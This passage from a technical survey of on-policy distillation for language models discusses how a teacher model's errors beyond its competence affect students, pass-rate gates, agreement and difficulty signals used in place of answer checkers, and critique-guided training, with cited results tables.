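This teacher recovered from most wrong beginnings and had serious trouble only near the end. But these problems were well within its competence, and it was free to write the rest of the solution itself. A teacher that solves a problem only occasionally would probably have trouble earlier, though the experiment didn't include one. A teacher's ability to recover also doesn't mean that its student will learn to recover. When Li and colleagues substituted only words such as "wait" and "but", which often introduce a correction, the student's use of them rose from 2.5 to 8.4 per solution. Its accuracy was 34.9%, not significantly different from the 32.9%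 it reached with about as many random substitutions.

Wang and colleagues respond to prefix failure by training on only the opening of each wrong solution, with reverse KL, and on the whole of each correct one, with forward KL. To choose where to stop, they track the teacher's average uncertainty about the next token, which is the same for right and wrong solutions at first and then becomes higher for the wrong ones. For Qwen3-4B, the two averages last crossed at about 100 tokens, a small fraction of a typical solution. The method raised that model's average on three competition sets from 62.6%, with ordinary self-distillation, to 64.9%. Accuracy was lower when they kept the wrong solutions whole, and also when they shortened the correct ones. But the method needs a checker to tell right solutions from wrong ones, so it can't be used where nobody has the answers.

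### Letting the teacher write

Another remedy is to have the teacher replace the bad part of a solution. *DTDD* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the student's solution into short segments and finds the first one where the student and teacher disagree strongly on average. The method discards everything from the start of that segment, and the teacher writes the rest. The student then trains on its own part with ordinary OPD and on the teacher's part by learning to reproduce it. In tasks made up of a series of actions, the teacher may replace only the action that caused the disagreement.

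Guiding a student through a problem it fails often helps when the teacher is strong. On mathematics, a student with no reasoning training reached 21.3% accuracy after about 70 updates with this guidance, compared with about 180 using ordinary distillation, though both ended near 22%. The table compares the two methods' success rates at the last point they shared.

| Task | Teacher | Student, ordinary OPD | Student, teacher takes over |
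|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores in a text simulation (ALFWorld) | 86.9% | 70.1% | 77.6% |
| Programming with tools, 2.8% of the text from the teacher | 60.6% | 33.9% | 35.0% |
| Programming with tools, about 50% from the teacher | 60.6% | 33.9% | 28.1% |
| Simulated online shopping (WebShop) | 18.7% | 21.2% | 11.6% |

In WebShop, takeover cut the student's success rate almost in half. The teacher had learned the task with a different product catalogue and page format, and in the rebuilt shop it succeeded less often than the student trained with ordinary OPD. He and colleagues attribute the result to this mismatch. Disagreement between the models triggers takeover, but it doesn't show which model is wrong. When the teacher is the weaker model, takeover will often replace a better action with a worse one.

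The programming results are a reason for caution about this explanation. When the teacher wrote half the text, takeover did harm even though the teacher was nearly twice as successful as the student, so too much takeover can be damaging in itself. Each comparison also comes from a single pair of runs. Still, 19 of the 23 comparisons fit a simple pattern in which takeover helps when the teacher is well ahead of what ordinary distillation achieves, and not otherwise.

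The success rate in WebShop is averaged over the whole task, so it doesn't show what happened on the particular purchases the teacher couldn't complete. It does show that a teacher that is expert in one setting can hurt the student's performance in a slightly different one. A pass rate measured with the old catalogue would not have revealed this.

The WebShop result is also odd because the student trained by ordinary OPD slightly outperformed its teacher. If it had been learning only to imitate, it should have approached the teacher's 18.7%.

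### How much does the teacher's guidance matter?

Ordinary distillation may depend little on what the teacher knows, according to *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026). The paper finds many unreliable signals in the teacher's supervision, and more of them with larger teachers, but removing these signals left the student's performance about the same. Most of the learning happened on tokens with low probability, and a single fixed penalty worked just as well as the teacher's varied signals.

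A language model samples each token from a probability distribution, so it occasionally picks an unlikely one, and in a long solution a single unlikely token can make the answer wrong. Training the model to pick such tokens less often makes its solutions more reliable, and doesn't require anyone to know the solution. The paper applies this idea without a teacher, penalising unlikely tokens more heavily where the student is less certain. Its method raised Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME by 35 points, about 17 more than OPD did.

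If this is right, a teacher that fails a problem does less harm in ordinary OPD than the formula suggests, because the student learns little from the teacher's specific choices. It would also explain how a student can outperform its teacher. In DTDD the teacher's own text becomes training data, so its choices matter much more, and a weak teacher clearly did harm.

The substitution experiments partly support this. When Li and colleagues replaced only the tokens that the teacher gave a probability below one in 100,000, about four per solution, accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.4%. Eleven substitutions at randomly chosen forks gave 32.9%. Preventing a few gross errors therefore helped more than making a larger number of ordinary corrections.

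But the teacher's choices also contain a good deal of useful information. Accuracy kept rising with more substitutions, almost to the teacher's own level. Training seems to transfer only part of this information. After OPD, the main student had a pass rate of about 49% on a larger set of problems, and further substitutions still improved that rate. An even smaller student rose from 28% to 59% when substitutions resumed after training. The fixed-penalty result is therefore better evidence of how much OPD transfers than of how much useful information the teacher has.

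### Better imitation without better answers

Developers often follow distillation by watching the loss, which falls as the student comes to resemble the teacher. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, prove that in a simple model this number carries no information about what the teacher lacks. Their model has three parties: the true function $t_0$, a teacher $t$ and a student $s$. They define an imitation error and a true error,

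$$E_{ts} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(t-s)^2\big], \qquad E_{t_0 s} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(t_0-s)^2\big],$$

where the averages run over random inputs. The true function depends on three hidden factors. The teacher reproduces its structure but lacks the third factor, whose strength is a number $\delta$ that the researchers can vary.

Hara and Hino show that training, including the imitation error at every point, is identical for every value of $\delta$. This is because the student learns only from the teacher's outputs, in which the missing factor never appears. However, the true error and its gap from the imitation error grow steadily with $\delta$, and grow faster when the true function is more complex. For example, suppose a teacher can predict house prices from size and age but cannot account for flood risk. A student can copy it perfectly, and its training will look the same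 whether floods hardly affect prices or halve them.

A student can also do badly because it is too small to imitate the teacher, which calls for a larger student rather than a better teacher. Telling this apart from failures caused by the teacher's errors requires the gap $E_{t_0 s} - E_{ts}$, which nobody can compute without some true answers.

Something similar happens in language models, though not always for this reason. In the main experiment by Li and colleagues, the student had adopted the teacher's choice at 23% of the original forks after 32 training steps and at 35% after 256. Its accuracy rose only from 46.7% to 48.8% over the same period. A Gemma student adopted almost a third of its teacher's choices and ended about as accurate as it had been early in training. In the main experiment, the teacher was still well ahead of the student, so gaps in the teacher's knowledge can't be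 the main explanation. Li and colleagues suspect that training corrects some choices but makes the student less certain about others that were already right.

Hara and Hino's proof covers small two-layer networks that output a single number, with a teacher whose only flaw is that it leaves something out. A language model that fails a problem often favors a particular wrong method, like the teacher that forgets to subtract the 6. Distillation then passes on the wrong method as well as the omission, and the loss still falls as the student learns that method.

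Whether a student can do better than an imperfect teacher depends on the kind of imperfection. Hara and Hino cite earlier work on simple linear models in which students learned from noisy teachers scattered around the truth and ended up closer to the truth than their teachers, given a suitable learning rate. Random errors cancel out over many examples, as they do with a judge's verdicts. But if the teacher lacks a factor altogether, that factor never enters the training signal, so the student can't learn it by imitation.

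## How can the boundary be measured, and does withholding supervision beyond it help?

Where a checker exists, developers can measure a teacher's competence by having it attempt a problem several times and counting the successes. Without a checker, they must rely on indirect signs such as confidence or agreement, which fail when the teacher makes the same mistake every time. In experiments that withheld the teacher's guidance on problems it failed, students' scores rose by at most about two and a half points.

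### Counting successes

If a teacher solves a problem with probability $p$ in each attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least twice in three attempts is

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3.$$

A teacher with a true pass rate of 0.3 therefore passes a two-out-of-three test about 22% of the time, compared with 50% for a teacher at 0.5 and about 90% for one at 0.8. The table compares this rule with rules that allow five attempts.

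| True pass rate | At least 1 of 5 | At least 2 of 3 | At least 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41% | 3% | 1% | under 1% |
| 0.3 | 83% | 22% | 16% | under 1% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 90% | 94% | 33% |

Two extra attempts improve the majority rule only slightly. Most of the rule's errors fall on problems with a pass rate near one half, where using or ignoring the teacher probably makes the least difference. Many problems have pass rates further from one half. In the data that Ma collected from Qwen3-32B, the model got all four attempts right or all four wrong on 65% of the problems.

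A few failures in a row are weak evidence that a problem is beyond a teacher. The 95% upper limit on the teacher's pass rate is the highest rate at which that many failures in a row would still happen one time in twenty. After three failures it is 63%, because 0.37³ is about 0.05. After 16 failures it is 17%, and after 64 it is 4.6%. Showing that a problem is beyond a teacher therefore takes dozens of attempts, and 64 attempts at each of 17,000 training problems would mean generating more than a million solutions. A *gate*, a rule that uses the teacher's supervision on a problem only if the teacher passes a test on it, needs fewer attempts because it only has to be right about most problems.

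### Putting a gate in front of distillation

*Verify Before You Distill*, an August 2026 technical report from the AllSpark Team, adds a two-out-of-three test to OPD. The team first checked whether the teacher's confidence in its own responses could replace the test and avoid the extra attempts. They sampled ten teacher responses to each of 2,400 mathematics and 2,400 programming problems, and split each set of problems at a pass rate of 0.7.

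AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates two groups. Here it is the probability that the teacher is more confident on a random problem from the reliable group than on one from the other group. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The teacher's confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 in mathematics but only 0.51 in programming.

On problems that the teacher solved less than half the time, its most confident response was wrong 61% of the time in mathematics and 84% in programming. Most of the teacher's responses to these problems are wrong, so the figures don't show that choosing by confidence is worse than choosing at random. But a developer who kept only the teacher's most confident answers for these problems would still keep mostly wrong ones.

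The extra attempts add little training time. In OPD the teacher only reads finished solutions, which is much faster than writing them, so it spends most of its time waiting for the student. In one run, the extra attempts raised the average utilization of the teacher's processors from 10% to 79%. In a matched comparison, the gate made each training step about 6% longer.

For each problem, the student writes four solutions, the teacher writes three, and the checker scores all seven. If at least two of the teacher's solutions are correct, training uses only the teacher's token probabilities, as in ordinary OPD. Otherwise it uses only GRPO, with the checker's verdicts on the student's solutions as rewards. This version of GRPO subtracts the group average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so if one of the four solutions is correct, it has an advantage of 0.75 and the other three have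 −0.25 each. On the mathematics problems that the gate rejected, all four student solutions earned the same reward in about 21% of groups for the smaller student and 15% for the larger, so those groups gave no training signal.

The students were Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which have 4 and 35 billion parameters. Each teacher was a copy of the student already trained with GRPO on one subject, which was mathematics, programming or following instructions. The teacher's score therefore also measures how well training on checker rewards works without distillation. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks. TrOPD is a rival method that uses no checker and limits the teacher's influence at each token according to how well its probabilities agree with the student's.

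| | 4B student | 35B student |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.9 | 58.7 |
| Ordinary OPD | 54.6 | 62.4 |
| TrOPD | 56.5 | 62.7 |
| OPD with the gate | 56.7 | 63.5 |
| The teachers themselves | 57.6 | 64.9 |

Gated OPD beat ordinary OPD in every subject at both sizes, by 0.6 to 2.5 points. Its 0.2-point lead over TrOPD at 4B could easily be due to chance. The clearest gain was in programming with the larger student. On one benchmark, ordinary OPD raised the student's score only from 60.0 to 60.2, while gated OPD raised it to 64.0, above the teacher's 62.7. Programming was also the subject in which confidence did not help predict reliability.

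On average, the gated students scored below their teachers, so distillation did not improve on what GRPO had already achieved. There is little reason to distil a model into another of the same size for a single subject, except as a test. Distillation is more practical for combining specialists. When one student learned all three subjects from three teachers, the gate raised its average from 53.4 to 54.5 at 4B and from 61.0 to 61.9 at 35B.

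### How strict should the gate be?

The researchers then gave the teacher five attempts per problem and varied the number of successes the gate required, using only the smaller student and mathematics problems. Scores on all three benchmarks were highest when the gate required three successes, at 1.9 to 3.7 points above ordinary OPD. Requiring one or two still helped on two of the benchmarks, but less. Requiring all five lowered the score on one benchmark to 52.0, compared with 54.3 for ordinary OPD.

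Binomial probabilities may explain this. A teacher with a pass rate of 0.1 has a 41% chance of passing a one-of-five test, so the test admits a good deal of bad guidance. A five-of-five test rejects a teacher with a pass rate of 0.8 about two times in three, and most of the guidance it rejects is useful.

A closed gate removes the teacher's guidance and replaces it with checker rewards. To separate the effects of these two changes, the researchers also trained students that skipped the rejected problems.

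| Training | No gate | Gate, rejected problems skipped | Gate, checker rewards instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4B | 62.2 | 63.5 | 64.7 |
| Mathematics, 35B | 71.6 | 71.7 | 72.3 |
| All three subjects, 4B | 53.4 | 55.0 | 54.5 |
| All three subjects, 35B | 61.0 | 61.8 | 61.9 |

Skipping alone beat ordinary OPD in all four settings, by 0.1 to 1.6 points. This is the most direct estimate so far of how much a teacher's guidance hurts on problems the teacher fails. The effect is small, as expected if ordinary distillation depends only partly on the teacher's particular choices. Checker rewards did better than skipping in mathematics. When one student learned all three subjects, checker rewards did slightly worse than skipping at 4B and slightly better at 35B.

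All of these scores are averages on new problems, so they don't show what happened to the student's pass rate on the rejected problems, where the harm should be greatest.

### Sorting problems by both models' success

The gate depends only on the teacher's success and DiffGate's weighting only on the student's, but DiffGate's results suggest that both matter. Its smaller student gained nothing on the programming problems it had never solved, where the teacher was also weakest. Tiwari and colleagues found that this student gained most, 1.13 more correct programs per problem, on problems it already solved in 5 to 11 of 16 attempts.

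In *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026) sorted 7,496 mathematics problems into four groups by the pass rates of the teacher and the student. The teacher was Qwen3-8B after further training with GRPO. It and each student attempted every problem eight times before distillation began.

| Group | Share, 0.6B student | Share, 1.7B student | Training |
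|---|---|---|---|
| Student never succeeded, teacher did at least once | 23% | 7% | Forward KL |
| Student succeeded sometimes, teacher more often | 54% | 36% | Reverse KL |
| Student succeeded more often than teacher | 4% | 8% | Skipped |
| Both succeeded equally often | 19% | 49% | Skipped |

The method uses forward KL to teach new steps and reverse KL to remove bad habits. Within each solution, it also trains on only a minority of the tokens, chosen mainly by how strongly the models disagree.

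This is a looser test than two out of three. A teacher that succeeds at least once in eight attempts counts as able to help a student that never succeeds, and a teacher with a pass rate of only 0.1 has a 57% chance of at least one success. The table shows average scores on eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Student | GRPO, no teacher | OPD, all problems | OPD, first two groups only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
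| 0.6B | 26.0 | 27.0 | 25.7 | 28.9 |
| 1.7B | 39.5 | 39.0 | 37.5 | 40.5 |
| 4B | 51.6 | 52.3 | 47.7 | 54.3 |

Skipping problems without changing anything else lowered scores by 1.3 to 4.6 points with reverse KL and by up to 5.6 with forward KL. But each run went through its problems only once, so the runs that skipped problems also made fewer updates (27 instead of 118 at 4B). The full method made just as few and had the best scores, so the lost training probably lowered scores more than the absence of those particular problems did. Most of these results come from a single run.

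Skipping also did little to protect the problems on which the student was ahead. Every method, including GRPO without a teacher, made the student worse on about half or more of these test problems. Chen and colleagues attribute much of this to regression to the mean, because they had picked problems on which the student did well in a few attempts, partly by luck that wouldn't carry over to new ones. Any boundary drawn from a few samples has the same bias, so some problems that a teacher seems to fail are ones it usually solves, and vice versa.

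Sorting did not compensate for a weak teacher either. When the teacher was Qwen3-8B before GRPO training, the full method scored 21.3, 29.7 and 36.8, well below GRPO alone at every size.

### Dropping what the teacher fails

Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, drop problems the teacher fails as a by-product of their method. They ask a strong teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, for five corrections of a student's failed attempt, discard those that end in a wrong answer, and train on the remaining one the student is most likely to be able to reproduce. If all five are wrong, the problem never enters the training data.

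The method beat its strongest rival by 2.4 and 1.8 points on average for its two students. On MATH, which had the lowest scores of the five benchmarks, it trailed by 2.6 and 1.8 points. Zhu and colleagues suggest that discarding wrong corrections may leave too little material on difficult problems, but they didn't test this. If they are right, the student trains on fewer of the problems it most needs to practise. A less drastic option is to keep such problems but give them less weight.

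They also call a student's failure "stubborn" if, out of five attempts, at least 60% are wrong and at least 80% of the wrong ones give the same answer. Both shares would be worth calculating for a teacher too, because scattered mistakes do less harm than repeated ones, and a gate based on the pass rate alone treats the two alike.

A single pass rate per problem can also be too coarse. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measures reliability at each point of the student's solution by having the teacher complete the solution from there 16 times and counting how many are correct. A student that imitated the teacher perfectly from that point on would succeed at the same rate. At the start of the solution, this measure is the ordinary pass rate.

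The paper applied this to a 1.7-billion-parameter student partway through distillation from a 4-billion-parameter teacher. Of 150 wrong solutions by the student, 65 were on problems that the teacher solved from scratch less than half the time. The other 85 would have passed a majority test, though the teacher may have been unable to recover from the student's error in some of them. Measuring every solution at many points takes far more computation than three attempts per problem.

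### What agreement can and cannot show

Without a checker, a developer sees the teacher's answers but not whether they are right. On the problem about triples of numbers, a model that always gave Gemini 1.5 Pro's usual wrong answer, 1, would be as consistent as one that always gave the correct answer, 601, so no measure of consistency could distinguish them.

Token probabilities don't solve the problem of measuring the boundary. Bahuguna found that Qwen2.5-7B's average certainty over a whole solution mostly reflects how predictable the prose is, since the answer is one token among about 600. The model is almost always certain of the answer token itself. Even when an attempt's answer disagreed with most of the others, the model typically favored that answer by odds of hundreds of millions to one.

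This certainty differed somewhat between correct and wrong answers, with odds above about 22,000 to one for 82% of correct answers and 76% of wrong ones. But the difference appeared only when Bahuguna pooled all the questions. Among attempts at the same question, certainty did not separate right answers from wrong ones. A gate selects questions, so it could in principle use the pooled difference, but six points is too small to help much.

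Agreement among repeated attempts is the most common substitute for a checker. *GATES* (Stein, Huang and Goldstein, 2026) used it to train a model without an answer key. The teacher and student were the same model, Qwen3-4B-Base, but the teacher could read the document that another model had used to write the question. The teacher answered each question eight times. If at least four answers matched, the student trained mainly on the solutions that led to that answer. Otherwise, training skipped the question.

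Accuracy on held-out questions rose from 46% to 62% with the gate and to 54% without it. Average accuracy on four public mathematics benchmarks rose from 20.2% to 35.4% with the gate and to 31.1% without it. Most of the benchmark gain came from distillation, and the gate added about four points.

The held-out result is less certain than it looks because the gate's advantage was only four answers out of 50, and the answer key was another model's most common answer to each question. Before training, Stein and colleagues also removed every question on which fewer than five of eight teacher answers agreed. This left less for the gate to do, so the result may understate its value.

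They say such a gate fails mainly through confident agreement on a wrong answer. When the model wrote its own questions during training, the benchmark average fell to 29.8%. They suspect that harder or less familiar questions lead to more of this false agreement.

*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) gives a condition under which agreement among a model's attempts can be trusted. If the wrong attempts are always spread evenly over $L$ different wrong answers, no wrong answer can make up more than $1/L$ of all attempts, so any answer with a larger share must be right. With two wrong answers, the threshold is one half. With only one, it is 100%, so even unanimous agreement doesn't show that the answer is right.

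The paper estimated $L$ on problems with known answers, using the cases in which the model's most common answer was wrong. The median was between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model, which puts the threshold at 67–75% agreement. But in about half of the cases $L$ is below the median, so the wrong answers are more concentrated and a wrong answer could exceed the threshold.

This also happens with stronger models. Bahuguna cites a study of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions. Both models answered about 90% of the questions correctly. For 60% of their errors, the model's answers were at least 80% consistent when the researchers reworded the question. Most of these errors were identical in every version, and the two models shared them 3.5 times as often as expected by chance. A second model from another company would therefore have confirmed many of the mistakes.

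High agreement among a model's answers is still some evidence that the most common one is right. In their study of voting, Zhang and colleagues found that the fifth of cases with the most agreement were clearly more accurate than average, though well short of always right. The strength of this evidence can depend on how the model was trained. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) compared two training methods on problems unlike those in training. As agreement increased, the accuracy of the most common answer rose from 60% to 89% with one method but fell from 53% to 43% with the other, forward KL. A developer who measured how well agreement predicted accuracy before distillation would have to measure it again afterwards.

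### Estimating difficulty without answers

Another approach is to estimate how hard each problem is and use the teacher only on easier ones. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui et al., 2026) compares several signs of difficulty that require no answer key with the share of other models that failed each problem. The table shows rank correlations on two sets of competition mathematics problems. A correlation of 1 would mean that the sign and the failure share rank the problems identically.

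| Sign | E2H-AMC | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| Answers change when the problem is reworded | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Answers vary between repeated attempts | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Solution is long | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Model is uncertain about each next token | 0.26 | 0.24 |

Rewording a problem can reveal a weakness that a single attempt misses. Qwen3-8B correctly solved a problem about complex numbers that three quarters of the models failed. Bao and colleagues then gave it seven versions of the problem, including one in Chinese and one written as a dialogue. It was right twice, gave the same wrong answer three times and gave no usable answer twice.

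Correlations of about 0.5 are useful for sorting a large set of problems but unreliable for judging any single one. Difficulty for other models can also differ from difficulty for the teacher. When Bao and colleagues split their eight models into two groups of four, the groups' rankings of the HARP problems correlated at only 0.52. The rewording test will wrongly class a problem as easy if the teacher gives the same wrong answer to every version.

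In a practical test, Bao and colleagues used consistency under rewording to decide which problems a small model should pass to GPT-5.5. The gains were modest: in four comparisons, this method beat the best alternative by 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 and 4.4 points, and in three of them the best alternative was choosing problems at random.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) lists other approaches. One is to have a model compare many pairs of problems, choosing the harder one in each, and to turn its choices into a score for each problem. The scores rank the problems by difficulty but don't show where the teacher starts to fail. A developer needs at least some problems with known answers to find that point.

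### Extrapolating from easier problems

A developer can find a threshold on problems that have an answer key and apply it to problems that don't. The agreement threshold of $1/L$ is meant for this. This approach assumes that a sign such as agreement or solution length means the same thing on both sets, but the problems without a key are often harder.

The available evidence suggests that this assumption often fails. Bahuguna's agreement test did not help on graduate-level science, but he notes that researchers had validated a similar rule on easier question sets, where voting seldom does harm. Bao and colleagues warn that their thresholds may not transfer to new models, prompts or tasks.

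*Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) trained a linear predictor to estimate a problem's difficulty from a model's internal activations. After training on olympiad problems labelled by difficulty, the predictor correctly rated a set of school-level word problems as easier. Because this transfer was from hard problems to easy ones, it doesn't show that a predictor trained on easy problems would recognise those beyond a teacher's competence.

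### Comparing judges with one another

Disagreement between judges can prove that a judge has made errors, even without an answer key, because when two judges give opposite verdicts on an answer, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 30 of 100 answers, they have made at least 30 errors between them, so at least one judge is wrong on 15 or more.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, generalises this into an alarm. A developer sets a minimum standard for the judges, and a program checks every possible answer key to see whether any would allow all the judges to meet it. If none would, at least one judge falls short and the alarm goes off. If the questions have right answers, the alarm in principle never goes off by mistake. But it can't identify the faulty judge, and it stays silent when the judges agree on the same wrong verdict. Leading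 models tend to make the same errors, so the alarm will miss many of the cases that matter most.

Similarity between judges can still help find broken ones. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared three locally run judges with two commercial ones on feedback that small models wrote for dental hygiene students. On six of seven criteria, it found no detectable difference between how well two of the local judges agreed with the commercial judges and how well the commercial judges agreed with each other.

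The comparison also revealed feedback that had been cut off and a commercial judge that reported invented facts no other judge found. But no dental hygiene expert has graded the feedback. DeShong and colleagues note that judges can agree and still be inaccurate, and they intend the procedure only to narrow the choice before experts look at the answers.

### A small hand-graded sample

Having people grade a sample of the answers does detect consistent mistakes, because the grades don't depend on any model. The calculation follows from the definitions of TPR and FPR. If a share $\theta$ of the student's answers is correct, the judge accepts a share

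$$a = \theta \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\theta)\cdot\text{FPR}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{a - \text{FPR}}{J}.$$

Suppose a judge accepts 46% of 10,000 answers and has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 on a hand-graded sample. The student's true accuracy is then about (0.46 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2), or 43%. The smaller J (TPR − FPR) is, the more an error in either rate distorts the result, and the formula doesn't work when J is 0.

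Shen and colleagues make better use of small samples by estimating the accuracy and both error rates together, and by limiting the error rates to a range that is plausible given the hand-graded answers. If the judge accepted 16 of 20 answers that people graded as correct, the method limits its true positive rate to between about 0.67 and 0.87. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all answers alike.

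The method assumes that the hand-graded answers come from the same mix of problems as the rest. If people grade mostly easy problems because those are quicker, J describes the judge where it is competent. To correct for this, Shen and colleagues group answers by the judge's confidence, which works only if confidence separates the problems a judge can handle from those it can't. In *Verify Before You Distill*, the teacher's confidence did not separate them in programming.

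Measuring J beyond the competence boundary therefore requires many hand-graded answers to problems from beyond it. With 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, a judge whose true J is 0 can easily appear to have a J anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2. Halving that range takes four times as many answers. Correct answers to such problems are also scarce. If the student gets 5% of them right, people have to grade about 1,000 of its answers to find 50 correct ones.

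## What can a teacher still contribute on problems it cannot solve?

A teacher that gets a problem wrong may still set it up sensibly, get most of the steps right or point to a mistake in the student's work. In several experiments, students did better with some of this supervision than with none, so skipping every problem that the teacher fails can discard useful supervision. But these experiments provide little evidence about problems far beyond the teacher's competence boundary, because some counted a problem as failed after one attempt and others mainly tested problems that the teacher usually solves.

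### Keeping failed problems at reduced weight

Ai and colleagues use *offline* distillation, a form of OPD that needs less compute. The student writes all its solutions before training starts, and the teacher computes its probabilities for them once. Training reuses this fixed collection, so any bad guidance in it affects the student repeatedly.

A teacher that fails a problem may still give useful guidance on some of the student's solutions to it, because one of these may be nearly right while another keeps starting over. Having the teacher complete each solution from many points would show where its guidance is sound, but would use up most of what offline distillation saves. Ai and colleagues use a cheaper measure:

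1. The teacher answers each training problem once, and a checker marks the answer.
2. A copy of the student trains only on the problems that the teacher got right.
3. For each student solution to the other problems, the researchers compare the probabilities that the copy and the original student give to every token.

They call the difference the *learnability* of a token:

$$\ell_t = \log \pi_{+}(y_t \mid c_t) - \log \pi_0(y_t \mid c_t),$$

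where $\pi_0$ is the original student, $\pi_+$ is the copy, and $y_t$ and $c_t$ are the token and the text before it, as in the OPD loss. A token whose probability rises from 0.20 to 0.25 has a learnability of 0.22, and one that falls from 0.20 to 0.10 has −0.69. The idea is that good guidance on other problems should make sound work more likely and poor work less likely.

The method averages learnability over each solution and measures how much it varies within the solution. Solutions with high, steady learnability get a weight of 0.35 in training, middling ones 0.25, and low or erratic ones 0.15. Solutions to problems that the teacher got right keep a weight of 1. The original student then trains on the whole collection. In the main mathematics experiment, average learnability was negative even in the top group (−0.07, against −0.14 in the bottom group), so the extra training made even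 the favoured solutions slightly less likely.

The table compares four ways of treating the problems the teacher failed. The teacher was Qwen3-8B and the student had 4 billion parameters. Each benchmark has 30 competition problems, and the student attempted each one 32 times.

| Benchmark | Full weight | No weight | Same reduced weight for all (0.25) | Weighted by learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
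| AIME 2024 | 66.4 | 67.1 | 68.7 | 69.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 58.0 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 60.0 |
| HMMT 2025 | 40.5 | 39.7 | 41.1 | 42.1 |
| Average | 55.0 | 55.5 | 56.4 | 57.1 |

Dropping the failed problems helped slightly on average, much as skipping them did in teacher-gated distillation, and keeping them at a quarter of the normal weight helped a little more. This fits the argument that a teacher's failure on a problem is a reason to doubt its guidance there, but doesn't prove the guidance is bad. The differences are small, though, and apparently come from one training run per setting. Giving all failed problems a single weight of 0.15, 0.25 or 0.50 produced averages between 56.3 and 56.6. With narrower boundaries between the three learnability groups, the average was 56.4, no better than with a single weight. The evidence for reducing the weight of failed problems is therefore stronger than the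 evidence for sorting them by learnability.

The label "failed" is also very rough. A teacher with a pass rate of 0.7 on a problem gets it wrong on a single attempt 30% of the time, so the failed problems surely include many that the teacher usually solves. Some of the benefit of keeping failed problems may come from these. The label depends on the answer checker too. The two experiments used the same teacher and mathematics problems but different versions of the checker, and failed problems made up 28% of the collection in the experiment with the larger student and 57% in the one with the smaller student.

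The programming problems used for training had no tests, so a teacher's response counted as a failure if it didn't end with one valid block of Python. Learnability weighting raised the larger student's scores by 1.7 and 1.8 points over offline OPD, but these gains aren't evidence about problems the teacher can't solve.

### Recognising an error without recovering from it

On-policy distillation (OPD) uses what the teacher would write next as supervision. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* tested whether the teacher can recognize a mistake in the text so far even when it would continue from it.

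The teacher completed each of the 150 wrong solutions described earlier from eight points, ranging from the beginning to about seven eighths of the way through. On the 85 solutions to problems that the teacher usually solved from scratch, the share of correct completions fell from 82% at the beginning to 29% at the last point, a clear case of prefix failure. On correct solutions it never fell below 93%, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. As the teacher adopted the student's mistakes, the share of its completions that ended in the student's wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%.

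The researchers then gave the same teacher the unfinished solutions without the correct answer and asked it to list any errors. A different model, Qwen3-8B, which had the answer, checked each listed error. Between 73% and 81% of the listed errors were real, whether the teacher could finish correctly from where the solution stopped 93% or 7% of the time. The pattern was the same with a smaller student, where 77% to 84% were real.

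*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) helps explain how this is possible by defining a critique as a claim together with a *witness*, which is evidence that lets someone else check the claim within a limited budget. The witness for an error could be a counterexample, a failing test, a broken constraint or an internal contradiction. When the student in the earlier counting example writes that there are 25 multiples of 5 between 1 and 100, the critic can show the error by dividing 100 by 5, without knowing how many numbers are divisible by 3 or 5. A critic can also object that a solution leaves out a crucial step, in which case the witness is the gap.

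These results are only indirect evidence about problems the teacher can't solve, because it could usually solve the 85 problems from scratch. The other 65 wrong solutions were to problems it solved less than half the time, and on those its correct completions fell from 14% to 5%. The researchers didn't test whether it could spot the errors in those solutions.

Even on the easier problems, the test measured only what share of the errors the teacher listed were real, not how many errors it missed. The test also counted a step as a real error if the step repeated an earlier wrong result or followed from one. More steps count as errors late in a wrong solution, so even careless criticism would be right more often there. The teacher's skill may therefore have declined somewhat even though the figure stayed at about three quarters.

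### Training on the critique

CriticOPD, the method built on this finding, changes distillation only when the student's solution is wrong or unfinished. The teacher receives the solution and the reference answer, and lists the errors with a short suggestion for each. The student keeps its text through the paragraph containing the last listed error, reads the critique and rewrites the rest. The teacher then computes probabilities for the new ending with the critique in its prompt. The student trains without the critique, so that it learns to correct itself without help.

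If $f$ is the critique, the push on each token in the new ending is

$$A_t^{f} = \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid c_t)}{\pi_S(y_t \mid c_t)}}_{\text{ordinary OPD}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid c_t, f)}{\pi_T(y_t \mid c_t)}}_{\text{effect of the critique}}.$$

The second term is positive for tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability once it has the critique. To measure its effect, the researchers took 132 points where a student had made an error and compared a continuation that corrected the error with one that continued it. Ordinary OPD favoured the correction by an average of 0.24 per token, compared with 1.47 when the teacher had the critique.

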